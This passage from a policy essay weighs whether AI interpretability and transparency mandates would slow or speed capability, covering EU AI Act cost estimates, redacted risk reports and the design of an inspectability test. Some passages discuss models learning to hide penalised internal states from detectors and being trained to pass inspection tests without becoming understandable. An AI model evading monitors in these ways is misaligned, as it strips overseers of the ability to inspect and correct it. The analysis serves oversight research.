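Orgad and colleagues, who are interpretability researchers, say that successful applications make up a relatively small fraction of the field's literature. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and many test their methods on small models and simplified tasks. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8 percent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described them as not actionable enough. Other AI researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas, and few of the citations credit a paper with changing a model's training or architecture.

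Selective publication makes successes look more typical than they are. Suppose 100 teams each try to improve a model through interpretability, none of the attempts has any real effect, and the measured gains vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If teams publish only gains above 3 points, about seven of them will publish, and their average gain will be almost 4 points. A reader who saw only those papers would expect a substantial improvement from a method that does nothing. Some attempts surely do produce real gains, but the same selection exaggerates them. Weak comparisons add to the problem, as Kantamneni and colleagues found, and so does a company's commercial interest when it reports on its own product.

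Understanding models may have improved them only slightly so far partly because researchers understand so little about them. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Nick Cammarata, who wrote the post, is more hopeful. One unit in an early image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats, which researchers had taken as a sign of hopeless complexity. Cammarata argues that the unit was detecting a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. If Cammarata is right, interpretability could eventually contribute more to capability than past results suggest.

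### The worry that interpretability speeds up AI

Some safety researchers would regard such a contribution as a harm. They want people to understand AI systems before the systems become dangerous, and the danger arrives sooner if the same findings help developers build stronger models. Orgad and colleagues cite several essays from 2023 that treat this as a "dual use" problem. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, also expected better interpretability to accelerate the science of deep learning, citing Hyena, and saw no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Anyone who shares this worry would have to count a Porter effect on capability as a drawback of a mandate.

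Orgad and colleagues reply that interpretability should serve the people who use AI, who benefit from better performance as well as from safety. This reply takes a different view of the goal and doesn't answer someone who thinks faster progress is dangerous. A better answer is that interpretability may help safety more than it helps capability. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text will miss more. Looking inside the models may become the main alternative. The measured gains in capability are modest. This favours continuing the research for now, but a breakthrough that explained large models well could change how much interpretability helps both safety and capability.

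A related objection is that using interpretability to improve a model can ruin interpretability as a way to inspect that model. Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example. In the online discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, critics warn that a model penalised for an unwanted internal state may learn to have the same state in a form that the detector misses. One participant notes that Goodfire's approach differs because it selects which parts of a training update to apply, but is unsure whether this avoids the problem.

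Because of this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model. Afterwards the probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original, though the team accepts that longer training might change this. A developer under a transparency mandate would face the same tension, because using the model's readable parts more heavily to raise performance might make those parts less trustworthy to an inspector.

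### Which gains a mandate could claim

Developers already pursue many of the gains from understanding models voluntarily, and a mandate should be credited only with gains that would not have happened without it. Interpretability accounted for 19 of the 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Delaney and colleagues reviewed. In 2026 OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

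Suppose that a developer would voluntarily spend 10 on interpretability and gain 15 from it, and that a mandate raises its spending to 30 and its gain to 23. The mandate adds 20 to the developer's spending and 8 to its gain, so it recovers 40 percent of its cost. Comparing the totals instead would give a misleading 77 percent. The additional spending is likely to earn less than the voluntary spending because a sensible developer starts with the most promising projects. The main exception would be research that every developer neglects because its rivals would share the benefit. A new architecture might be an example, since others can copy it once it is public.

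The relevant gain is smaller still for an architecture mandate. The improvements to Gemma, the repairs to the model trained on Dolci, and the design of Hyena all came from studying ordinary networks, so developers could have had them without building inspectable ones. Only further gains from a more readable design would count in the mandate's favor. Such gains may exist, since altering features worked better in Mack and colleagues' inspectable model than in an ordinary one with a sparse autoencoder. Measuring them would require giving two teams the same budget, one with an inspectable model and the other with an ordinary model and the best available tools, and comparing how much each team improved its model. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

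## What firms have done under existing AI transparency laws

Most published figures on the cost of AI laws are forecasts, and the best-known date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted its AI Act. There is less evidence on what firms have done, and it mainly concerns documents, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### Where the 17 percent figure comes from

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), contractors for the European Commission, estimated in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that the Act would add 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk system, plus 13.5 percent for verifying that the system complies. These figures are often attributed to the Commission itself. The contractors considered a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five proposed requirements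 would create, estimated how many minutes each would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of data, security tests and extra staff.

| Requirement | Estimated cost | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | 1.6% |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 2.6% |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 2.1% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 4.6% |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 6.3% |
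| Total | €29,277 | 17.2% |

The two requirements closest to transparency, documentation and information for users, account for 4.7 percentage points of the 17 percent total. Almost two-thirds of the cost comes from human oversight and from robustness and accuracy. Using 17 percent as the cost of transparency therefore overstates it more than threefold, even if every estimate in the table is right.

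It is also unclear how often a firm would pay. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost, but they compare it with a one-off development cost and write that the tasks cover the system's whole life. A firm would spend 17 percent of its development budget if it paid once and 86 percent if it paid every year for five years.

The hourly labour rate is another weak point. Most of the experts consulted at a workshop thought €32 was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it for all staff time would raise the total cost from 17 to about 31 percent. But firms already do some of this work, such as testing their systems' accuracy. After allowing for that and for learning, the researchers expected the cost to fall to 11 percent by 2025. The size of that reduction is largely an assumption, because they supposed that the best-prepared industry would avoid half the cost.

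The 13.5 percent is the €23,000 cost of certification divided by the same €170,000 development cost. (One passage in the study calls it a percentage of the compliance costs, but the arithmetic works only with the development cost.) Of the €23,000, €18,200 pays an outside body for about 50 hours of review, testing and auditing. The other €4,800 pays for paperwork, and the researchers based the hours on an earlier estimate for laptops. They assumed that an outside body would examine every high-risk system, but the final Act lets most providers of systems for the listed uses assess their own. The combined figure of 31 percent therefore applies to few firms, and it may also mix a yearly cost with a one-off cost.

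Neither percentage is a sensible estimate for a frontier model. If such a model cost €100 million to develop, 17 percent would be €17 million, while €29,277 would be 0.03 percent. The real cost could fall between those amounts or outside them, because the researchers' estimate is based on hours of work on a small system. It also leaves out legal advice and the cost of launching late. In its analysis of AI regulation, the UK government adds that counting compliance costs misses effects on small firms, consumer trust and market uncertainty.

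### How the same study produced a €31 billion forecast

The Center for Data Innovation used these estimates to calculate a much larger cost. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. The €31 billion total can be reproduced by taking 17.2 percent of about €182 billion, which is Renda and colleagues' higher projection of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025.

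CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be a tenth of the total. The full 17 percent applies only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements. With both corrections, the study's estimate for 2025 is between €347 million and €726 million, plus up to €727 million for certification.

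CEPS is right about the calculation, but its own answer depends heavily on the assumption that 10 percent of systems would be covered. The study's upper estimate for 2025 is €11.4 billion if every system is covered. It falls to €1.1 billion if only a tenth are, and to €0.7 billion after allowing for what firms already do. If the true share were 30 percent, the last figure would be €2.2 billion. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged the assumption in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, arguing that the proposal defined high-risk systems expansively. Renda and colleagues had acknowledged that the actual share was unknown.

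Mueller also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was false, and CEPS suggested that Mueller had added two of its figures together. But the study does contain a total of €401,450, which is the upper estimate of the first-year cost for a company with 100 employees that has to set up a quality management system (formal procedures for controlling how it develops and checks its products). For a company with 50 employees, the upper estimate is €319,000, so Mueller's figure was only somewhat too high for a firm of that size.

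According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff considered it misleading to count the cost of a quality system because most AI companies already had one. For companies that don't, this cost matters more than the 17 percent. Setting up the system costs roughly €180,000 to €293,000, before any spending on individual products. A company with ten products could spread this over all of them, at €18,000 to €29,000 each, while a start-up with one product would bear the full cost.

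An industry estimate is in the same range. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put operating costs at €300,000 a year, more than €200,000 of it for certification. No one can check these forecasts against actual spending until the high-risk rules apply.

### ITIF's case about American firms

The Center for Data Innovation is part of ITIF, whose funders include large technology companies. ITIF returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026), which argues that the Act falls mostly on American firms because they supply most of the models and many of the high-risk systems that Europeans use. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. Chinese firms sell less in Europe,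 so they can spend more of their money on research.

Nagrath also points out that fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover, even if AI is a small part of the business. That maximum applies to banned practices. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, including the transparency duties, the maximum is 3 percent. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, so a 3 percent fine would be about $8.5 billion and a 7 percent fine $19.7 billion, compared with a projected $13 billion a year in revenue from AI.

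This is still a very large possible penalty, and it could make a cautious company hold back a product whose legal status was unclear. But it is not a cost of complying, and Nagrath does not measure what any firm has spent on compliance or what research any firm has abandoned. The unequal burden is also less striking because the firms that bear most of the cost also earn most of the European revenue.

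### What companies say they will do

Renda and colleagues examined 408 position papers that companies and other organisations had sent to the Commission about its plans before the law existed. At least 46 mentioned compliance costs, while up to 344 expressed no explicit concern about costs of any kind. This suggests cost was not the main worry for most respondents, though they were commenting on a general outline and could not yet know what the law would require.

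Some interviewees in the same study said they might avoid making regulated systems. If they did, measured compliance spending would be low because the rule had discouraged innovation, as with the French firms that stayed just below 50 employees.

### What companies have signed, withheld and published

Firms' clearest public choice so far has been whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in another way.

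The signatures suggest that most leading developers considered the documents an acceptable condition of selling in Europe. They don't show how burdensome the documents were, because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the law, and signing makes its dealings with the regulator more predictable.

Companies have also kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly about using personal data for training. Apple postponed its AI features the same year, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. These decisions show that regulation can delay Europeans' access to AI, but they are weak evidence about the effects of transparency duties, and even weaker evidence about effects on capability, since both companies had built the products and offered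 them elsewhere.

Public disclosure has not clearly improved. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, the year the EU AI Act's documentation duties took effect. Changes in the index's questions and in the companies it covers may explain part of the fall. Much of the documentation the Act requires goes to regulators and business customers, so a developer can comply fully and still score badly.

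There is also little evidence that the prospect of regulation has moved research towards interpretability. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have shifted towards seeking only a partial understanding of models, which is evidence against such an effect, and safety and commercial value are enough to explain developers' continuing interest in the field. None of the current laws rewards more interpretable designs, so this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a law that did.

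California's SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates what readers can miss when a company edits what it publishes. Anthropic released a redacted version and gave a private one to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible.

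The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but conveyed more certainty than the company had. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration as a warning sign. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Private access let METR learn something that readers of the document could not. Anthropic gave that access voluntarily and could refuse individual requests, so this case does not show what a regulator would obtain by law from an unwilling company.

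### Faster progress while disclosure laws were in force

METR reviewed the report as part of a larger investigation, which offers the best available measurement of capability growth inside a regulated developer. Between August and October 2026, its team examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The EU's documentation duties and SB 53 were both in force by the time of the investigation, but the faster improvement alone doesn't show that transparency laws do no harm.

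The finding does not support that conclusion, because METR's estimate is far too uncertain to reveal a modest slowdown. Suppose the laws had slowed Anthropic's research by 10 percent. Without them, the company would have progressed at 2.2 times its earlier pace instead of 2, but the METR team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main analysis, which used an index combining many benchmarks, gave a speed-up of 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

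The acceleration also had other causes. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026 to help from AI. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Help from AI on that scale could easily hide a slowdown from writing reports. The episode shows that documentation requirements like the current ones are compatible with very rapid progress, but it provides almost no information about rules that would change how developers build the models themselves.

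The investigation also shows why surveys are a poor substitute for measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. An employee may prepare an experiment 12 times faster but wait just as long for the computers to run it, so the company can gain much less than the employee does. For the same reason, a staff estimate that a law wastes half their day could be a misleading guide to its effect on capability.

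A proper statistical test would compare developers under a transparency law with similar ones outside it. Few such comparisons exist, because the AI Act covers any company whose models reach European users, and California's law covers most of the leading American developers. Researchers would also need to know when models first existed. If a law delayed releases without slowing research, a study using release dates would wrongly show slower capability growth. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

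### What Anthropic would not let METR publish

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

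If Anthropic is right, publishing the evidence would have spread useful knowledge to its competitors, as public reports on chemical mixtures did among Pennsylvania's gas companies. A public disclosure rule could therefore raise capability across the AI industry in the short run but reduce the leading developer's reward for making the next discovery.

The redactions show that Anthropic thought disclosure would harm its competitive position enough to justify secrecy. They are weaker evidence that rivals would have gained much. Companies have other reasons to keep internal records private, and METR, which had seen the material, reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. Rivals might also lack the computing power or staff to copy what they read. Still, Anthropic could have given another reason, such as security, but it cited competitive harm, the effect economists would look for.

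The hidden material included internal training metrics and other evidence of how quickly research was progressing. An explanation of how a finished model makes decisions might be less useful to a competitor. Requiring developers to disclose some facts about a model's reasoning would probably do less harm to their competitive position than requiring them to disclose facts about how they trained it. The two kinds of disclosure overlap when the way a model works reveals a new architecture, as it might under a mandate for inspectable designs.

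### Uncertainty about the rules

Part of Meta's complaint about the code of practice was that it was unclear what the law required. In the Brookings commentary *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue that such uncertainty harms innovation far more than regulation itself does. They find the evidence on regulation mixed, whereas studies in several industries link uncertainty to less investment, less research and fewer patents.

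A firm that cannot recover the money it invests has good reason to wait. Suppose a new model design costs 100 to develop and is equally likely to earn 160, if regulators accept it, or 70, if they demand expensive changes. The firm expects to earn 115, so investing now yields an average profit of 15. But if regulators will decide within a year, the firm can wait, invest only if they accept the design, and make an average profit of 30. Even if the delay reduces the value of that profit by a tenth, waiting is worth 27. A firm that knew it would earn exactly 115 would have no reason to wait. The average burden of the rule is the same in both cases, so the uncertainty alone causes the delay.

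The closest evidence in the Brookings commentary is about medical devices. Companies that introduce the first device of a new type spend about a third longer in the American approval process than companies that follow, and the delay shrinks when regulators issue objective guidance. An unfamiliar AI architecture could face the same difficulty because inspectors would have no agreed way to examine it. The commentary also cites nanomedicine's slow progress from discovery to application, and a study of uncertainty about monetary policy, which is much less relevant to AI laws.

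This evidence makes it likely that uncertainty is harmful, but it does not establish that uncertainty is worse than the rules themselves. To show that, researchers would have to compare a clear rule, an unclear rule of the same strictness, and no rule in the same industry. The effects of uncertainty are also hard to separate from the effects of the rules. For example, the shift from radical to incremental innovation under the GDPR may reflect both the restrictions on data and firms' doubts about what the law allowed. And a clear rule can still be very burdensome, as a law that required weight-sparse transformers would be.

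In its proposal to postpone the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, the European Commission warned that missing standards and delays in appointing national authorities could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The postponement gives firms more time, but it helps them plan only if the standards arrive well before the new deadline. Until the standards arrive, a company deciding how to build a high-risk system still has a reason to wait, and the later deadline lets it wait longer.

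Companies in the United States don't know which state AI laws will survive. In late 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws the administration considers burdensome. The order's stated purpose was to free companies to innovate, but Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that it may have the opposite effect. A developer preparing for New York's law, for example, has to consider both the cost of complying and the chance that a court will strike down the law after the developer has paid that cost.

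## How well the economic evidence fits AI development

Several writers have applied Porter's argument to AI, although nearly all the evidence on it comes from rules on pollution, disclosure and personal data. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, a 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, Meyers and de Streel found very little research on whether the argument holds even for digital rules in general.

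### The case for applying Porter to AI

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the law professor Abiri, makes the fullest case. It rejects the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race, partly because well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Its main support is a meta-analysis of 58 studies, which Abiri says confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation".

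The footnote for that claim wrongly cites Cohen and Tubb, who covered 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness and most often found no significant effect. The number 58 matches the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which found more innovation, but only green innovation. That supports the weak version of the hypothesis, but Abiri relies on the strong version, in which innovation more than repays the cost. Neither meta-analysis establishes the strong version. Meyers and de Streel make a similar mistake when they cite Zhang and colleagues in support of it.

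Most of Abiri's other examples compare good regulation with worse regulation. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms test new products under supervision, and it cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent compared with the regulator's usual process. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These improvements don't show that firms innovate more under a rule than without one. IBM reported that data standards cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but it adopted those standards voluntarily. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but it asked investors about digital assets.

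The example of electric cars is stronger. Abiri credits California's zero-emission mandate with creating the market in which Tesla grew. If so, the rule advanced the technology, though much of the reward went to a new company instead of the carmakers that had to change. The rule would still count as a success if the measure is capability across an industry.

*Let's not forget Porter's Hypothesis when regulating AI* (Chatterjee, 2023) cites no meta-analysis. It attributes to Porter the idea that regulation may harm innovation while an industry is young and help it later, but Porter and van der Linde's argument was about how governments write rules, not the industry's age. Chatterjee's own research found that regulation prompted innovation further up the supply chain in dyes and chemicals, but could reduce incentives to innovate in American biopharmaceuticals over the long run. If age does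 matter, the advice for AI depends on whether the industry is still young, and the article offers no way to tell.

Both authors make a reasonable case that regulation need not slow AI, but neither considers a rule that limits which models developers can build. Each condition behind Porter's argument needs to be checked separately for that kind of rule.

### Whether developers neglect profitable research

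A rule can repay its cost only if firms were passing up profitable research. Researchers at Resources for the Future expected such missed opportunities to persist mainly where competition is weak, but AI companies compete fiercely. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down alone. Developers under that pressure have a strong incentive to adopt any discovery that makes training cheaper, and the leading ones already fund interpretability research.

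But competition can also lead developers to neglect profitable research. Suppose that research on inspectable design costs a developer 10 and eventually earns 18, but takes staff away from the next model. A developer that does this research alone loses 12 in sales to its rivals, so it ends up 4 worse off. If every developer does it, nobody loses sales and each gains 8. This illustrates Porter and van der Linde's fifth reason for regulation, which is that a common rule stops firms from gaining ground by avoiding an investment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the choice to slow down for safety in the same way.

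The figure of 18 is an assumption, though, because nobody has measured what such research would earn. Developers may also have good reasons to avoid slow research. A project might cost 10 and earn 30 after two years, in a field where each year brings a 50 percent chance that a new architecture will make the work useless. The project would earn 7.5 on average, less than its cost, so a sensible developer would drop it. An architecture mandate could make the project profitable, but only by blocking the design that would have replaced the old one.

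The usual explanation, that firms overlook savings, fits AI poorly. The explanation that rivals hold one another back fits better, but it shows only that a mandate could help.

### How far findings spread

Spillovers are perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect a Porter effect in AI, because knowledge moves quickly between developers. Abiri reports that 65.7 percent of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023 were open source. In one survey, a third of workers with AI skills and one to five years' experience had changed jobs within a year. Contracts can protect particular secrets, but not the general know-how that workers take to their next job.

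Interpretability findings probably spread at least as easily, since researchers publish many of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top" that depends partly on other companies adopting safety innovations Anthropic has published. He describes what Anthropic intends but does not measure how much other companies have gained.

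Spillovers cause underinvestment only if each developer's own gain is also smaller than its cost. Knowledge about how to improve capabilities leaks too, yet developers spend heavily on it, presumably because even a few months' lead is valuable. Publishing safety work also benefits the developer that does it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If good safety research attracts staff, developers will do more of it even without a rule.

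About 12 developers have probably trained models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the earlier formula for two or more firms, if a project costs 10, a mandate benefits all 12 when each gains between 0.83 and 10 from every project. That range is wide, so spillovers could plausibly justify some intervention. But if half the projects duplicated the others, the lower limit would double to 1.67.

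### Whether the usual measures capture capability

Even a convincing study of patents or productivity would reveal little about how well models perform. Developers keep many training methods secret and publish others without patenting them. Patent applications also normally stay confidential for 18 months, and by then a developer may have replaced the model that used the invention.

Productivity has a different problem, because economists often have to measure output by revenue. Suppose a developer's new model does four times as much work as the old one, and competition cuts the price of each task to a quarter. Revenue stays the same, so if costs also stay the same, measured productivity doesn't change even though the model is much better. This scenario is plausible, since by Abiri's account a training run that cost $4.6 million in 2020 cost $450,000 two years later.

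Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but they compress differences near the top of the scale. For example, a regulated developer's model might score 80 percent on a test while an unregulated developer's scores 90. If their later models score 96 and 98, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but the regulated developer's model still makes twice as many errors. A researcher who used the gap in points would wrongly conclude that the rule had become less harmful.

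Studies based on patents and productivity can support the claim that firms respond to rules with research, and they offer some evidence about costs. They are very weak evidence that a mandate would raise or lower AI capability. A better measure of that effect would be how many months regulated developers trail unregulated ones on the same tasks.

### Lags when models last for months

In the Quebec study, productivity gains outweighed the early losses only in the third and fourth years. A leading AI model may stay current for less than a year. If the gains from a mandate took as long to appear in AI, developers might learn to make a design inspectable only after others had abandoned it.

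The lag would probably be shorter in AI. A manufacturer has to order and install equipment, while an AI developer can try a new design in its next training run. AI is also doing more of the development work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the big AI companies, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

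Faster research does not necessarily make the rule less of a burden, though. Suppose developers need 24 months to make an inspectable design competitive, and an unregulated rival releases a new model every six months. The rival releases four models in that time. If AI doubles the speed of all research, developers need only 12 months, but the rival releases a model every three months and still releases four.

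The setback shrinks only if AI speeds up work on inspectable designs more than it speeds up other research. At the moment the opposite seems more likely, because an AI agent can run a benchmark and immediately check whether a change raised the score, but there is no agreed score for how inspectable a model is.

### Whether developers could avoid the rule

Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with little oversight. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43 percent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But these founders were only considering a move, and the survey also reflected worries about capital and talent. Moving would also do little to help a developer avoid a law like the EU's AI Act, which applies to models that reach European users wherever the developer is based.

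Developers are more likely to sell a different model in the regulated market. A developer could train an ordinary model for most of the world and spend the same amount on an inspectable one for the regulated country. If the inspectable design needs eight times as much compute to reach the same capability, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the inspectable model would be about 11 months behind. Capability elsewhere would hardly suffer. But the developer would have less reason to improve a model that brought in only a small part of its revenue, so a rule in one small market would produce little of the innovation that Porter expected.

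A company that has written a safety report for one country can reuse it in others at little cost. Meyers and de Streel write that global companies sometimes apply European rules everywhere to avoid running separate versions of a product. They add that few other countries have copied the AI Act, which makes the Act more likely to put Europe at a disadvantage.

Some foreign competitors also face rules. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The search company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed it. Later, once the required documents had become standard, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks. This suggests that delays from paperwork can shrink quickly with experience, though it doesn't show that delays from harder engineering requirements would do the same.

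A mandate could also cover only the models that developers sell. Developers could then build an opaque model for their own research and use it to develop an inspectable one for customers. This option becomes more valuable as AI contributes more to research. It would reduce the burden of the rule, but inspectors would be unable to understand the most powerful models.

### Naming an architecture or setting a result

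Meyers and de Streel conclude that regulation is most likely to encourage innovation when it corrects a real market failure, firms have a workable alternative to switch to, and firms can choose how to comply. They reject both general deregulation and the idea that regulation is inherently good for innovation. Amazon, Booking.com, Microsoft and several public regulators supported the project.

Of these conditions, the need for an alternative is the hardest for an architecture mandate to meet. Meyers and de Streel argue that carbon pricing encouraged innovation because firms could increasingly turn to renewable energy, electrification and more efficient processes. Without such options, it would have worked mainly as a tax. No developer has shown that a highly inspectable design works at the frontier. The most readable language models are tiny, and the largest inspectable one becomes readable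 only at its final step. A strict mandate today would probably just add costs for developers that could comply and ban the models of those that couldn't.

The effect on innovation also depends on how strict the rule is. Meyers and de Streel report that many studies find an inverted U: a lax rule adds paperwork without changing what firms do, a stricter one prompts innovation, and a very strict one costs more than the innovation is worth or drives firms out of the market. Porter and van der Linde's preference for strict rules therefore holds only up to a point, and nobody knows where that point lies for AI.

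A long transition period would give developers time to find a workable design, but also time to lobby. Meyers and de Streel say this happened with the EU's ban on new combustion engines. They also worry that the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules will encourage companies to stall on technical standards.

An architecture requirement also fails the flexibility condition, because it is the kind of design standard that Porter and van der Linde warned against. If a law required weight-sparse transformers, for instance, researchers would work on making them cheaper. Nobody would benefit from finding a different design that was equally readable at a tenth of the cost, because developers could not legally use it.

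But design standards don't always fail. In the early 1990s the EU mandated the GSM standard for mobile phones, while the United States let several standards compete. Meyers and de Streel credit the mandate with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. Critics of the EU's common charger rule feared that it would prevent progress beyond USB-C, but no better standard seems to have appeared elsewhere yet.

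These cases differ from AI in two ways. Phones have to work with networks, and chargers with phones, so a common standard is useful even if it isn't the best one available. AI models don't need to share an architecture to work. A common design would let inspectors reuse their tools, but that is a smaller gain. GSM also went through years of development before the mandate, whereas inspectable architectures are still experimental.

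The main advantage of a design standard is that regulators can check it. An inspector could count a model's nonzero weights in minutes. Under a performance standard, the inspector has to measure whether people can understand the model, which is much harder.

### What a test of inspectability would need

Regulators can measure sulphur dioxide from a chimney, but they have no comparable way to measure inspectability. Meyers and de Streel describe the same difficulty across digital regulation, where harms are harder to quantify than carbon emissions, so regulators struggle to set the right level of strictness or tell whether a rule is working. Without a test, a performance standard for AI would be little more than the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent". Developers would not know what to build, and two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

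One possible test would score inspectors on how well they predict a model's behavior. Suppose a model refuses a loan. An inspector examines its internal workings, identifies the signal that caused the refusal, and predicts what the model would do if that signal were weaker. A technician then weakens the signal and runs the model again. The score is the share of correct predictions across many decisions. A second group would make the same predictions from the model's inputs and outputs alone. If that group got 70 percent right and the inspectors got 85 percent, seeing inside the model would have added only 15 points.

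A test like this would let developers choose the architecture. An ordinary network could pass if its analysis tools were accurate enough, and so could a design nobody has thought of yet. Researchers could use the score to compare designs, and AI agents could use it as a target. Regulators could announce a low pass mark and a schedule for raising it, much as governments can raise a carbon price as they learn how firms respond.

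The test would have to be large to be fair. Suppose the pass mark is 85 percent and the test uses 100 decisions. A model with a true score of 90 percent would fail about 4 percent of the time, and one with a true score of 80 percent would pass about 13 percent of the time. With 1,000 decisions, both errors would almost disappear. But if each decision took a researcher a day to trace, as the simple circuits in OpenAI's sparse models did, the larger test would take one person more than four years. AI tools could do much of this work, but regulators would then need to know that the tools were reliable.

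Developers might also train models to pass the test without making them easier to understand. A model could have signals that respond correctly whenever an inspector changes them, while other parts of the network influence decisions in ways the test doesn't examine. Carmakers similarly cheated on emissions tests. Meyers and de Streel suggest that a simple phase-out of combustion engines would have been harder to evade than emissions limits, which is an argument for a design standard. For AI, keeping test cases secret and changing them often would reduce the problem, but probably not eliminate it.

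A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing a list of architectures that it presumes to be inspectable and letting developers use tests to prove that other designs are equally good. Meyers and de Streel recommend using official guidance this way, as a safe harbour rather than the only accepted way to comply. They warn that guidance tends to become a requirement. For example, developers that don't sign the EU's code of practice can expect more requests for information. American pollution rules had the same weakness, because firms that chose the expected technology got their permits more easily.

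A performance standard with a credible test fits Porter and van der Linde's advice much better than an architecture requirement does. Until such a test exists, a regulator has to choose between a precise rule that may require the wrong technology and a flexible rule that nobody can enforce consistently. Funding research on such a test would be a sensible first step and would not slow developers down.

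### When slower progress is the aim

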